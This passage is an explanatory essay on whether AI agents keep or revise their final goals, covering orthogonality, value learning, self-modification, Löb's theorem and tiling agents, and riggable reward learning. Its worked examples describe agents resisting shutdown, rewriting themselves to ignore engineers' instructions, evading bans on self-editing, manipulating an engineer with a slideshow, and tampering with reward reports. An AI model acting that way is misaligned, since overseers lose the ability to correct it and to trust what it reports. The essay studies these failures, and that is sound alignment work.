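Some people see evidence for the discovery premise in history. In a summary of his 2024 paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis. Dung agrees that intelligence and competence in moral thinking seem to be connected, though he mentions Werner Heisenberg as a striking exception. But these scientists had grown up among other people and mostly cared about them to some degree, so intelligence may have helped them see what their existing values implied. Their example tells us little about a machine that began with no concern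 for anyone.

Moral internalism, which many philosophers accept, holds that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must have some motivation to do it. But some motivation may not be enough. A smoker can be convinced that he ought to quit and still light another cigarette. Dung likewise argues that the case for thinking a superintelligence must be moral rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies. To conclude that a machine would give up making paperclips, the realist needs a stronger motivation premise, namely that seeing the moral facts clearly produces a desire that overrides every other.

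She could say that moral insight removes the old desire instead of outweighing it. People's aversions sometimes fade once they come to see them as prejudices. This is plausible when the aversion depended on a feeling that its object really was bad. The paperclip machine's desire doesn't depend on any belief that paperclips are good, so moral insight may not remove it.

Even the modest form of internalism would still be a problem for a value-locked agent, because moral knowledge would give it another final value, however weak. An agent that foresaw this would have reason to avoid moral philosophy, as Gandhi avoids the pill. Müller and Cannon worry that a superintelligent planner couldn't avoid it, since understanding the world seems to include understanding agents and their ethical reflections. But the planner can learn what people believe about ethics, and predict what they will do, without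 trying to settle whether they are right.

### The regress

Suppose that there are no moral facts, or that the machine can't find them. It might still try to improve its final value by learning, as it improves everything else. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains why this seems impossible:

1. Not every change for the better is learning. If a blow from a hammer happened to improve someone's thinking, she wouldn't have learned anything.
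2. To learn, a system has to compare how it is doing with how it should be doing, and adjust itself to reduce the difference.
3. So to learn a better final value, the system needs a standard by which the old value falls short.
4. But then the standard is what the system really wanted, and the old value was only a means of meeting it.

The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, learned to protect its queen because losing the queen usually loses the game, but it will still sacrifice the queen when that leads to a win. To learn to give winning less weight, the program would have to judge winning by some other standard, and we could then ask whether reflection would lead it to reject that standard too.

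Petersen traces this argument to Aristotle and Hume. An animal's goal of gathering purple berries is partly a hypothesis that the berries are nourishing, which the animal can test by eating them. A final goal, like the desire for paperclips, contains no such hypothesis.

This bears on Müller and Cannon's dilemma. They consider rescuing the standard argument by claiming that reflection on final goals is impossible, because comparing two utility functions requires a superior goal. Orthogonality would then hold even for general intelligence. Müller and Cannon complain that nobody who uses the argument has stated or justified this assumption. The regress partly justifies it, but shows only that an agent can't *learn* a new final value the way it learns about berries. Its values might still change in some other way, and the regress might have a stopping point.

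### A fixed value at the top

An agent can stop the regress by judging everything else against a single value that it never revises. Petersen discusses a design that Bostrom favors, which works like the sealed envelope. The agent revises its guesses about which utility function is right, but never the criterion that makes it right.

Petersen warns of "thinkful wishing", in which people decide to want the world as it already is, whereas in wishful thinking they believe it is already how they want it. The fox who can't reach the grapes does this when he concludes that they are sour. An agent unsure which utility function is right may be tempted to settle on one that is easy to satisfy, much as the machine with the envelope might swap in an easier letter.

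### A value still to be discovered

People often seem to have a final value that they can't yet describe in detail. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, who becomes generous after the ghosts' visits. We could say that Scrooge replaced his final goal of hoarding wealth with that of spreading good cheer. Or we could say that he had always wanted to be happy and found out that hoarding money wasn't making him so. On the second account, he learned a great deal about his final value without replacing it. Philosophers known as specificationists think that much reasoning about ends consists of working out what an abstract goal like happiness involves.

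Bostrom similarly suggests that people often seem content to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

In the sealed envelope case, the engineer had written something definite, so the machine's guesses about her letter were right or wrong. "A happy life" may not describe anything so definite. If quiet contentment and ambitious struggle both fit the description, Scrooge can't discover which of them he had wanted all along. He has to choose, and his value becomes more specific when he does. The diamond agent had the same problem with carbon-14, which its original goal neither included nor excluded.

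### Many values and no umpire

In Petersen's own proposal, any value can be revised to fit better with the agent's other values and beliefs. If you want some grapes and can't reach them, you might look for a ladder or stop wanting them, depending on what else you believe and want. People revise their beliefs in the same way. If you saw a tiny flying elephant just after taking a hallucinogen, you would probably doubt your eyes, but you might believe them if you were visiting a secret genetics laboratory. In each case, you make the change that conflicts least with your other beliefs and desires. Petersen compares this to seating guests at a wedding, where some get on and others don't, and you look for the arrangement that works best overall.

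He applies the idea to Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who had to decide whether to accept a job at Harvard. When a colleague told him to apply his own theories, Raiffa reportedly replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact, he and his wife did score the two jobs on ten objectives. Then they spent a week behaving as though they had made up their minds, to see how well they slept. Petersen invents scores for three objectives and two possible sets of weights:

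| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Neither job is better on every objective, so the choice depends on the weights. If the Raiffas choose Harvard and then sleep badly, they might conclude that they gave culture too little weight, or that they are just nervous. They can adjust any of these judgements in light of the others.

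Petersen suggests building a machine with many simple final values and rules for combining them. An engineer who wanted it to care about human happiness might reward it for smiles, laughter, contented sighs and people's reports that they are happy. If it were rewarded only for smiles, it might cover the planet with tiny smiling faces. With all these signals to reconcile, it might come to suspect that a single thing lies behind most of them, and start pursuing that. He admits that nobody knows how to do this, and that one failed attempt with a superintelligence might leave no chance to try again.

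It isn't clear that this escapes the regress. Petersen says we could regard maximal coherence as the agent's one fixed goal, and so as its umpire. But a goal of coherence, unlike a goal of making paperclips, leaves open what else the agent values. The Raiffas could reach one perfectly coherent set of values on which they would move to Harvard, or another on which they would stay at Columbia. An agent whose only fixed commitment is to coherence can therefore come to want different things for their own sake, so it isn't value-locked in the sense that matters to an engineer. A paperclip maximizer, though, may already be coherent, in which case a drive for coherence would give it no reason to change.

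### Tidying up values

*Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes another way reflection can change values. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Scientists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest example with values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and conflicts with others.

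A scientist who simplifies a theory still has to fit the data. An agent that simplifies its values has to trade simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. Suppose an office machine values paperclips, staples and string for their own sake, and dislikes glue. It notices that all four hold sheets of paper together. It could keep its four separate values, value everything that holds paper together except glue, or drop the exception. Let each separate rule cost the machine 1, and let c be the cost of overturning an old judgement:

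| New set of values | Cost | If c = 0.5 | If c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate values | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Things that hold paper together, except glue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Things that hold paper together | 1 + c | 1.5 | 3 |

A machine with little conservatism ends up valuing glue, which it used to dislike. The more conservative machine keeps its old judgements about all four things, but it also comes to value tape and magnetic clips, which it had no opinion about before. Neither machine discovered a moral fact or derived the value of tape from a higher goal.

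Both machines did need a drive to simplify, and the regress suggests that an agent wouldn't acquire one from reflection alone. An engineer might include it deliberately, or it might be a side effect of how the machine learns. Agents may also have it to different degrees, or only about some subjects. As Ngo points out, people who systematize their moral views rarely feel the urge to systematize their taste in food. He thinks AIs may systematize their values less than people do, because they will probably have more room to store complicated ones. He also doubts that simplifying values would often lead to a goal as bizarre as filling the universe with tiny molecular shapes, since an agent that cared at all about its present values would find such a goal alien.

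Values can also become narrower. Ngo imagines an AI that wants resources in general and is then trained in a setting where money is the only resource. If wanting money is simpler, the AI may lose its wider goal.

### Reflection may have no single endpoint

Ngo imagines that an AI's systematized values might include doing what a person would have wanted in some idealized setting. Some philosophers similarly define what is valuable for you as whatever you would care about if you knew all the relevant facts and had reflected on them properly. Under this definition, people can be mistaken about what they should value even if moral realism is false.

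The definition works only if ideal reflection leads to one particular set of values. Suppose Raiffa could reflect for as long as he liked before choosing a job. One version of him first spends a year in Harvard's seminar rooms, grows absorbed in research, and settles on the weights 5, 3, 2. Another first spends a year going to concerts in New York and settles on 3, 3, 4. Each later learns everything the other knows. They might then agree on the weights, but they need not, because they disagree about how much research and culture matter, and no fact about either city settles that. Each may also think his own way of reflecting was the right one.

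Defining the ideal way to reflect as the one Raiffa would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like holding a vote on voting systems without knowing how to count the votes. We could instead use the method he approves of now, but he may be torn between several, or approve of one that would mislead him. If a month in a monastery would persuade him to give up his career, he might see this beforehand as brainwashing and afterwards as insight. Without an independent fact about what is worth pursuing, it is hard to say which is correct.

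Different ways of reflecting might still agree on a great deal. For example, hardly any plausible version of Raiffa would decide to devote his life to eating bricks. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, every path ends at the same point, whereas if orthogonality is true, most points could be the end of some path. There might also be a moderate number of endpoints, in which case an agent's starting goal would influence its final goal without fully determining it. Or an agent's goal might never settle.

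### One explicit goal or many loose ones

These arguments apply much more strongly to some agents than to others. The paperclip machine has an explicit utility function, so it can compare any proposed change with its existing goal. Petersen's mutual adjustment doesn't apply to it, because it has only one final value and no others to adjust it against. To work out what the machine would want after ideal reflection, we can imagine it with more knowledge and the same utility function. Only the realist's argument directly challenges its goal, and for that argument to work, moral knowledge would have to extinguish or add to a desire that never depended on moral beliefs.

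An agent with many loosely held values is much more likely to change them by reflecting. The adult in Müller and Cannon's example, who lets a child win a game, already cares about both winning and kindness. When he steps back from the game, he finds that kindness matters more to him. Reflecting may also change how much he cares about each from then on. Häggström suggests that this human flexibility is a sign of confusion about what we want, not of greater intelligence. Even if he is right, an agent confused in this way could still be brilliant at science.

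Müller and Cannon's objection therefore has more force for an AI whose values are structured like a person's. But reflection wouldn't necessarily lead such an AI to human values, or to good ones. It might start with some curiosity, some desire for resources and some concern for people, and combine these into a desire for power. It also might not stay open to further change, because once it had a single explicit goal, it would have the same reason as the paperclip machine to keep that goal.

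## Can an agent that rewrites itself keep its goal?

The paperclip machine has the same reason to protect its goal that Gandhi has to refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly every agent has such a reason, whatever its goal. When an agent changes its own program, it changes everything it will do from then on. If it improves its planning, it will plan faster forever, but if it corrupts its goal in the process, it may work against that goal forever. So an agent that judges a rewrite by its present goal will nearly always prefer a future self that shares that goal.

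Omohundro called this tendency a drive, meaning only that it will be present unless something counteracts it. *Instrumental convergence*, an archived Wikipedia article, compares it to people's tendency to fill out their income tax forms every year. Just as people can do their taxes without feeling an urge to, the machine can keep its goal without being fond of it, because keeping the goal helps it make paperclips.

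An agent also has reason to find out what its goal is. Its designer may have buried the goal in a complicated algorithm, where the agent could damage it while trying to make the algorithm faster. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books but might start burning them after a mutation or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist. Omohundro expects self-improving agents to write out their utility functions explicitly and guard them to prevent such changes.

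He doubts that engineers could stop such agents from rewriting themselves. A machine barred from editing its own code can build a second machine to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that. But while a machine has a reason to get around a ban on faster planning, it has no similar reason to get around a ban on changing its goal.

### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to

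Omohundro argues that an agent has a motive to keep its goal, and Gandhi can easily act on that motive because he knows what the pill does. But an agent that rewrites itself may have to choose between upgrades without knowing exactly how they will affect its goal.

The machine's reason to protect its goal is also limited, because it wants to keep the goal only for the sake of making paperclips. Suppose an upgrade would double its output but has a 5% chance of corrupting the goal, after which it would never make another paperclip. The upgrade multiplies its expected output by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the machine should accept it if it can't find a safer one. After ten such upgrades, its expected output is about 613 times the original, and the chance that it still has its original goal is 0.95^10, or about 60%. After a hundred upgrades, that chance is about 0.6%, even though each upgrade was the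 right choice for a paperclip maximizer.

A machine that wasn't in a hurry would look for safer upgrades first. Still, the example shows that an agent can care about nothing but its goal and knowingly take risks that will probably destroy it. To be value-locked, an agent needs a reliable way to rewrite itself as well as a motive to keep its goal.

### Three agents with a tempting rewrite

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the motive is effective. At every step in their model, an agent chooses both an ordinary action and the utility function (or policy) it will use at the next step. It can make any change it likes.

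"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" defines three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes it will always follow its present policy. A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, and it correctly predicts what it will do after a rewrite.

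Suppose the paperclip machine can keep its current utility function or install a new one that gives every outcome the highest possible score, 1. If it keeps the current function, it will run its press tomorrow and make a batch of paperclips, which that function scores at 0.6. If it installs the new one, it will be satisfied with any outcome and leave the press idle, which the current function scores at 0.

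| Agent | Judges tomorrow by | Expects tomorrow's actions to come from | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it installs the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Tomorrow's utility function | Either policy | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Today's utility function | Today's policy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Today's utility function | Tomorrow's policy | 0.6 | 0 |

The hedonistic machine changes its goal, and the realistic one keeps it. The ignorant one rates keeping and changing its goal equally, so it might change it by accident.

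Everitt and colleagues prove that always installing the function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent. If the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a further 0.9, the total value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most any policy can achieve. They also prove that, for the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same value.

The theorem about the realistic agent is the formal version of Omohundro's argument. Write π₁ for the agent's first policy and πₜ for the one it has at step t, after any number of rewrites. Let Q₁(h, a) be the expected total of the *original* utility if the agent takes action a after history h, allowing for what a does to the agent itself. If π₁ was optimal by this measure, then for every history h that the agent actually reaches,

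Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

However the agent has rewritten itself, its choices are as good by its original standard as the ones it would have made at the start. The proof begins with the first action. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q₁, and each action includes a choice of the next policy. If an available policy would respond badly to some observation, choosing it would lower the agent's expected score, because the agent gives every observation at least a small probability. So the agent chooses another policy. The next policy is therefore as good as the first, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

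The theorem guarantees more about what the agent does than about what it wants. Everitt and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility to following that policy. The paperclip machine could therefore replace "make paperclips" with "do whatever my old policy would have done" without ever acting differently. It would no longer value paperclips if we define a final value by what the agent represents to itself, but its final value would be unchanged if we define it by what it leads the agent to do.

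A realistic agent can also cheat without changing its utility function. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. If the agent is realistic, it won't do this, because it would then play worse chess. But if its goal is to receive reports of winning, the theorem doesn't rule out that it will alter the program that sends the reports.

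### Approving a successor that reasons as you do

In this model the agent knows the consequences of every rewrite. An agent that rewrites itself to become more intelligent doesn't, because if it could predict every move its successor would make, it wouldn't need the successor. It has to approve the successor on general grounds, perhaps that it has the same goal and will act only on sound reasoning.

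Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, using agents whose decision systems approve building very similar agents with similar goals. They called these tiling agents because each generation repeats the pattern of the last. In the simplest version, an agent acts only on what it can prove. It trusts its successor if it can prove that everything the successor concludes is true (*Tiling Agents*, LessWrong).

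Suppose the machine's goal is that its factory never burns down. It reasons with a set of axioms T, and it takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It wants to build a successor with the same axioms, goal and rule, but much better ideas about what to try. It can easily prove the following about any action b:

If the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe.

To conclude that the successor won't burn down the factory, it needs one more line:

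If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

The machine acts on T's proofs every day, so this ought to be the easy part. But Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any system T that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

T can therefore prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T already proves. So the machine can show that an action b would be safe if proved safe only when T already proves that b is safe. To approve its successor this way, the machine would have to find those proofs itself, which means doing all the successor's reasoning in advance.

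The same problem arises even for actions the machine knows to be disastrous. Suppose T proves that lighting a bonfire in the warehouse is unsafe. The machine still can't prove that its successor won't light one, because it would have to show that T never also proves the bonfire safe. That amounts to showing that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

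Löb's proof relies on a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Let ψ be "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves ψ. T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves ψ". Combining this with ψ, it proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. So T proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves ψ, then φ".
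4. But that sentence is ψ. So T has proved ψ, and by step 1 it proves φ.

The argument applies whatever the agent's goal is, and the theorem doesn't make that goal drift. A machine that acts only on proof will refuse to build the successor, so it will keep its goal but give up the chance to become more intelligent. That is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to do both.

### Ways around the obstacle

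The machine can use stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A machine that reasons with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons with T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons with T₉₈. Each successor has slightly weaker axioms, and the hundredth, which reasons with T₀, can't approve another. Starting with stronger axioms only postpones this. A machine that started with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and rewrote itself a thousand times a day would reach T₀ in less than three years.

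An endless sequence of theories, each proving that the next is sound, would avoid this problem. But in *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), Yudkowsky reports a theorem that no theory in such a sequence is true of the ordinary whole numbers. The paradox shows what could go wrong if the machine has to press a button at least once, on any day. The machine reasons that tomorrow's version will take only actions that ensure the button eventually gets pressed. Since it trusts tomorrow's version, it can leave the button alone today. Tomorrow's version reasons in the same way, as does every later version, so none of them ever presses the button.

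Benja Fallenstein, another researcher on the problem, found an endless sequence of theories in which each proves only that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough for some goals, such as never letting the factory burn down. If the factory were going to burn down, it would do so on some particular day, and a theory that could calculate events up to that day could prove that it burned. If that theory is consistent, it can't also prove that the factory never burns. But a consistent theory could wrongly prove that someone will eventually press the button, because no single day without a press would refute it. So this weaker kind of trust suits goals about things that must never happen better than goals about things that must happen eventually.

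The machine could also require its successor to submit every plan for approval. It would then only need to check the successor's proofs, which is much easier than finding them. But the successor could never act faster than the machine could check, so part of the new system would stay as slow as the old one.

The most promising solution may be to stop requiring proof. An agent that maximizes expected utility can build its successor while allowing, say, a 0.1% chance that its axioms are faulty. If every generation uses the same axioms, those axioms are faulty for all of them or for none, so the total risk stays at 0.1%. In the upgrades above, by contrast, the machine took a new 5% risk each time. Here the risk grows only when a generation adds something new that might be wrong.

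Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says he didn't show that such agents would tile. The logical inductors that Garrabrant and colleagues described in 2016 have one of the properties needed for tiling. If a logical inductor supposes that its future self will be very confident of a statement, then on that supposition it becomes confident of the statement now. But a logical inductor only forms beliefs, and an agent that approves a successor also has to trust the successor's decisions.

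Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several that use versions of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. This can help with tiling because an agent that decides afresh after each discovery may foresee that it will later make a choice it now wants to avoid. It then has a reason to rewrite itself, even if its goal never changes.

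### When it pays to want something else

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes that an agent's changes to itself don't affect what it perceives. They describe this assumption as mainly technical, but it fails when others can see the agent's goals and treat it accordingly.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that can read your utility function. He threatens to shoot you and then destroy everything you value highly unless you change that function. A stronger agent that could read the paperclip machine's code could likewise threaten to melt down the machine's million paperclips unless it came to want tacks instead. By its present standard, the machine should agree, because refusing would leave no paperclips, while agreeing would save the million even though it would never make another.

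It may seem that a change of goal could never be the best choice. Whatever the machine would do after the change, it could surely do without it. Miller and colleagues answer that changing the utility function may itself be one of the actions that lead to the best result. The villain doesn't care how the machine behaves as long as his scanner shows that it wants tacks. They expect most goal changes to need three conditions:

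1. The agent expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes to a new one.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The machine may want to change even if nobody threatens it. In one of their examples, an agent called Alice can be nice or mean to the machine. Her being nice is worth 10 to the machine, and she will be nice if she expects a reward that lowers its utility by 3. The machine promises the reward. But once she had been nice, it would get 10 by breaking its promise and 7 by keeping it, so it would break it. Alice foresees this and is mean, and the machine gets 0. Now suppose the machine visibly adds a term to its utility function that subtracts 5 if it breaks this promise. Breaking the promise would then be worth only 5, so the machine would keep it. Alice is nice, and the machine is 7 better off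 by its old standard.

Miller and colleagues' longest story is about an AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of turning it off. The AI would prefer to fool them but calculates that they would probably catch it. So it rewrites its utility function to give half the weight to the programmers' wishes, and later extends its concern to all of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) mentions a similar bargain, in which criminal machines accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid imprisonment.

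An agent that cared only about honesty might do badly, though. Suppose a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If attackers know the castle is weak, they will destroy it, and the machine loses 10. If they know it is strong, they will go away. If they can't tell, they will raid the fields, and the machine loses 2. When everyone knows that the machine can't lie, its silence reveals that the castle is weak, so it loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. If everyone knows that it can lie, it loses only 2. How an agent would alter its goals therefore depends on which games it expects to play.

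A series of reasonable changes can also end very badly by the agent's original goals. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance by each agreeing to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The allies calculate that peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. Both choices were correct by the goals the former paperclip maximizer had when it made them, but it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

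The machine could have protected itself during the first change by adding a rule against any later change that its original utility function would oppose. But its ally would then have less reason to trust it, because the rule would let the machine stop valuing thumbtacks whenever that would bring more paperclips. Allies would also have to worry that the machine had hidden a program that would restore its old goal. The machine itself might search for such a program, since by then it wouldn't want its old goal back.

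These cases supply the premise missing from the original argument against locked values. In them, an agent reasons correctly from its final value and ends up with a different one. This change depends on other agents that are strong enough to matter and can see inside the machine, not on a general tendency of intelligent minds to revise their goals. Miller and colleagues agree that an agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its values. More intelligence can also make a change less likely, for example by making an agent a good enough liar to fool its programmers and keep its goal.

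Some of the cases may not require a new goal. The machine could hand Alice's reward to a device that releases it automatically once she has been nice. If the machine were updateless, and Alice could tell, it might also keep its promise with paperclips as its only goal, because a policy of keeping such promises would have looked best from the start. Miller and colleagues mention that an agent's decision theory probably matters in cases like blackmail, but they set the question aside. Neither approach works against the villain, because he demands that the machine change its goal.

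An agent can also benefit from being visibly unable to change its goal. If the machine's utility function is on a chip that it can't rewrite, and the villain knows this, he gains nothing by making his threat. But the worried programmers would have more reason to turn this machine off than one that could change.

### Agents that are meant to revise their values

Engineers may want an agent's values to change as it learns from them. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent would try to prevent this. If the agent wants paperclips today and expects the engineer to give it another goal tomorrow, it can protect paperclip production by rewriting itself to stop taking instructions. The engineer could avoid this by having the agent judge its plans by whatever goal it ends up with, but then the agent has a reason to influence which goal that is.

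In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong describes a conflict between following one's present values and learning one's future ones. This conflict gives an agent reason to manipulate the learning process, which Armstrong calls motivated value selection.

Suppose a factory machine makes 10 boxes of paperclips and 4 boxes of tacks a day, regardless of which product anyone wants. This evening it will ask an engineer which product matters, and its score for the day will be the number of boxes of the product she names. If the machine doesn't try to influence her, there is a 20% chance she will name paperclips. It could first show her a slideshow promoting paperclips, which would raise the chance to 90%. Making the slideshow would take time and reduce the day's output by one box of each product.

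| | Boxes of paperclips | Boxes of tacks | Chance that she names paperclips | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 |
| Show the slideshow, then ask | 9 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4 |

The machine makes the slideshow, even though it knows beforehand that it will end the day with fewer paperclips and fewer tacks, and so do worse on both of the goals it might have been given. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that agents that learn their goals while pursuing them can make choices like this.

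Such an agent might also refuse to learn. Suppose it gives each product half weight if it never asks. Its expected score from not asking is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, which is higher than the 5.2 it expects from asking honestly, so without a slideshow it would choose not to ask.

Armstrong's earlier remedy is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When its values change, it gains as many points as it expects to lose by the change, or loses as many as it expects to gain. In the factory, the machine could get 6 extra points whenever the engineer names tacks, so that either answer leads to a score of 10. The slideshow would then give it 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (3 + 6) = 9, so the machine wouldn't show it. However, an indifferent machine also has no reason to help the engineer answer well. If her phone line breaks before she can reply, the machine won't give up even one box to repair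 the line.

### Learning that an agent can't rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define two properties that a better learning process would have. A process is unriggable if the agent's expected final reward function is the same whatever policy it follows. In the factory, no plan could then move the expected weight on paperclips away from 0.2. The slideshow would score 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2, less than asking would.

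Beliefs normally have this property. Under the condition of trust Skyrms uses, an agent can't expect an investigation to move its probability in a particular direction. The machine's values lacked the property because the engineer's answer *made* one product matter. The second property, uninfluenceability, restores it by requiring the machine to learn its goal the way it learns facts. Each possible world determines which goal is correct, or how likely each goal is to be correct, and the machine only finds out which world it is in.

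Suppose the right goal is whichever product the engineer preferred this morning. The machine gives paperclips a probability of 0.2. It knows that after the slideshow, she would certainly name paperclips if she had preferred them all along, and would name them 87.5% of the time even if she had preferred tacks. She therefore has a 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9 chance of naming paperclips, as before. But if she does, the probability that she preferred them this morning is only

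0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22

The machine has spoiled its best source of evidence, and has hardly moved its own estimate. It does better to ask her straight away.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse also holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough. Otherwise, an agent may be able to exploit a process without rigging it. For example, suppose the next truck is equally likely to bring wire, good for 10 paperclips, or nails, good for 8 tacks. The engineer lets the load determine the machine's goal, and lets the machine decide beforehand which load stands for which goal. Each goal has a 50% chance whatever the machine decides, so it can't rig the process. But it can raise its expected score by matching each goal to the load that serves it. If wire stands for paperclips and nails for tacks, it always receives the material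 it needs, and its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. Under the opposite rule, its score is 0.

An uninfluenceable learner has a fixed final value. For the machine with the sealed envelope, that value is to make whatever the engineer preferred this morning. A riggable learner's goals change, but its desire to score well on whichever goal it ends up with stays fixed. It resembles the hedonistic agent in this way.

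### Where the agent ends and the world begins

AIXI is separate from the world it acts on. It sends actions and receives observations, but nothing in the world can read or rewrite its utility function. Researchers call an agent embedded if it is part of its own environment, as any physical machine is. Everitt and colleagues mention two ways such an agent could modify itself. A humanoid robot could do it deliberately by plugging itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover could do it accidentally by running into a rock and damaging its computer.

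Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers only the changes an agent's own actions make to its program, not other agents' attempts to rewrite it. It also assumes that the agent already knows which of its actions are rewrites. The rover didn't know that driving into rocks could change its program. Until it learned this, it was in the same position as the ignorant agent, however realistic its design.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents treat a successor as a program they can reason about. A proof that the program is safe applies to a physical machine only if the hardware runs the program correctly. No theorem about the program rules out a faulty chip, so even a machine that had solved Löb's problem could only estimate how likely its successor was to be safe.

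Miller and colleagues assume that other agents can look inside an agent and find its goal written there. But a machine with limited computing power makes most of its decisions by using proxies rather than consulting its utility function. If its goal of making paperclips has spread into thousands of habits, it could rewrite its utility function to satisfy a villain who scans it and go on making paperclips for years. Such a machine would be hard to intimidate into a real change of values, and it would also have trouble proving to an ally that it had made one.

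An agent that learns its goal must not be able to change the facts that determine the right goal. The engineer's preferences this morning meet this requirement, because nothing the machine does now can alter them. But she may also want it to respect her preferences next year, and those will depend partly on what it says to her. If the learning process tracks her preferences as they change, the machine can influence its own goal by influencing her. A process that doesn't track them will keep the machine serving this morning's wishes even after she has changed her mind.

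## Would agents with fixed goals lose to agents without them?

An agent could keep its goal through every rewrite of itself and still lose to a rival with a different goal. If the paperclip machine has to compete for metal, energy and computing power, some goals may make competing easier than others. In that case, intelligent agents with fixed goals might be possible but short-lived.

The philosopher Nick Land takes the extreme view that the only agents left after such a competition would be those that want intelligence for its own sake. He starts with Omohundro's drives, the subgoals that help with almost any final goal, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Defenders of orthogonality treat these drives as means, but Land thinks they are the only real purposes. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes his claim that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except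 through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy means overgrowth. Loyalty, for example, may have begun as something that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and people now value it for its own sake. Land expects the same to happen with intelligence, because he thinks an agent that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that uses it for anything else.

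Pollack finds this history of our values plausible but doesn't think it determines what he should want. If nature has no purposes, he is free to choose his goals, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies. The paperclip machine could likewise accept Land's account of where goals come from and keep making paperclips.

The agents Land expects to win would also have a fixed goal. An agent that always wants more intelligence for its own sake is as value-locked as one that always wants paperclips. So even if Land is right about which agents win, he has only shown which fixed goal is most competitive.

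Land also changes the story about Gandhi's pill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee, because he would need the pill to understand the changes. Land thinks anyone who refuses it is putting some fixed value above thinking, and that defending the refusal concedes his point because the defense relies on thinking. But Gandhi can rely on reasoning to work out what is true without letting a drug change what he wants.

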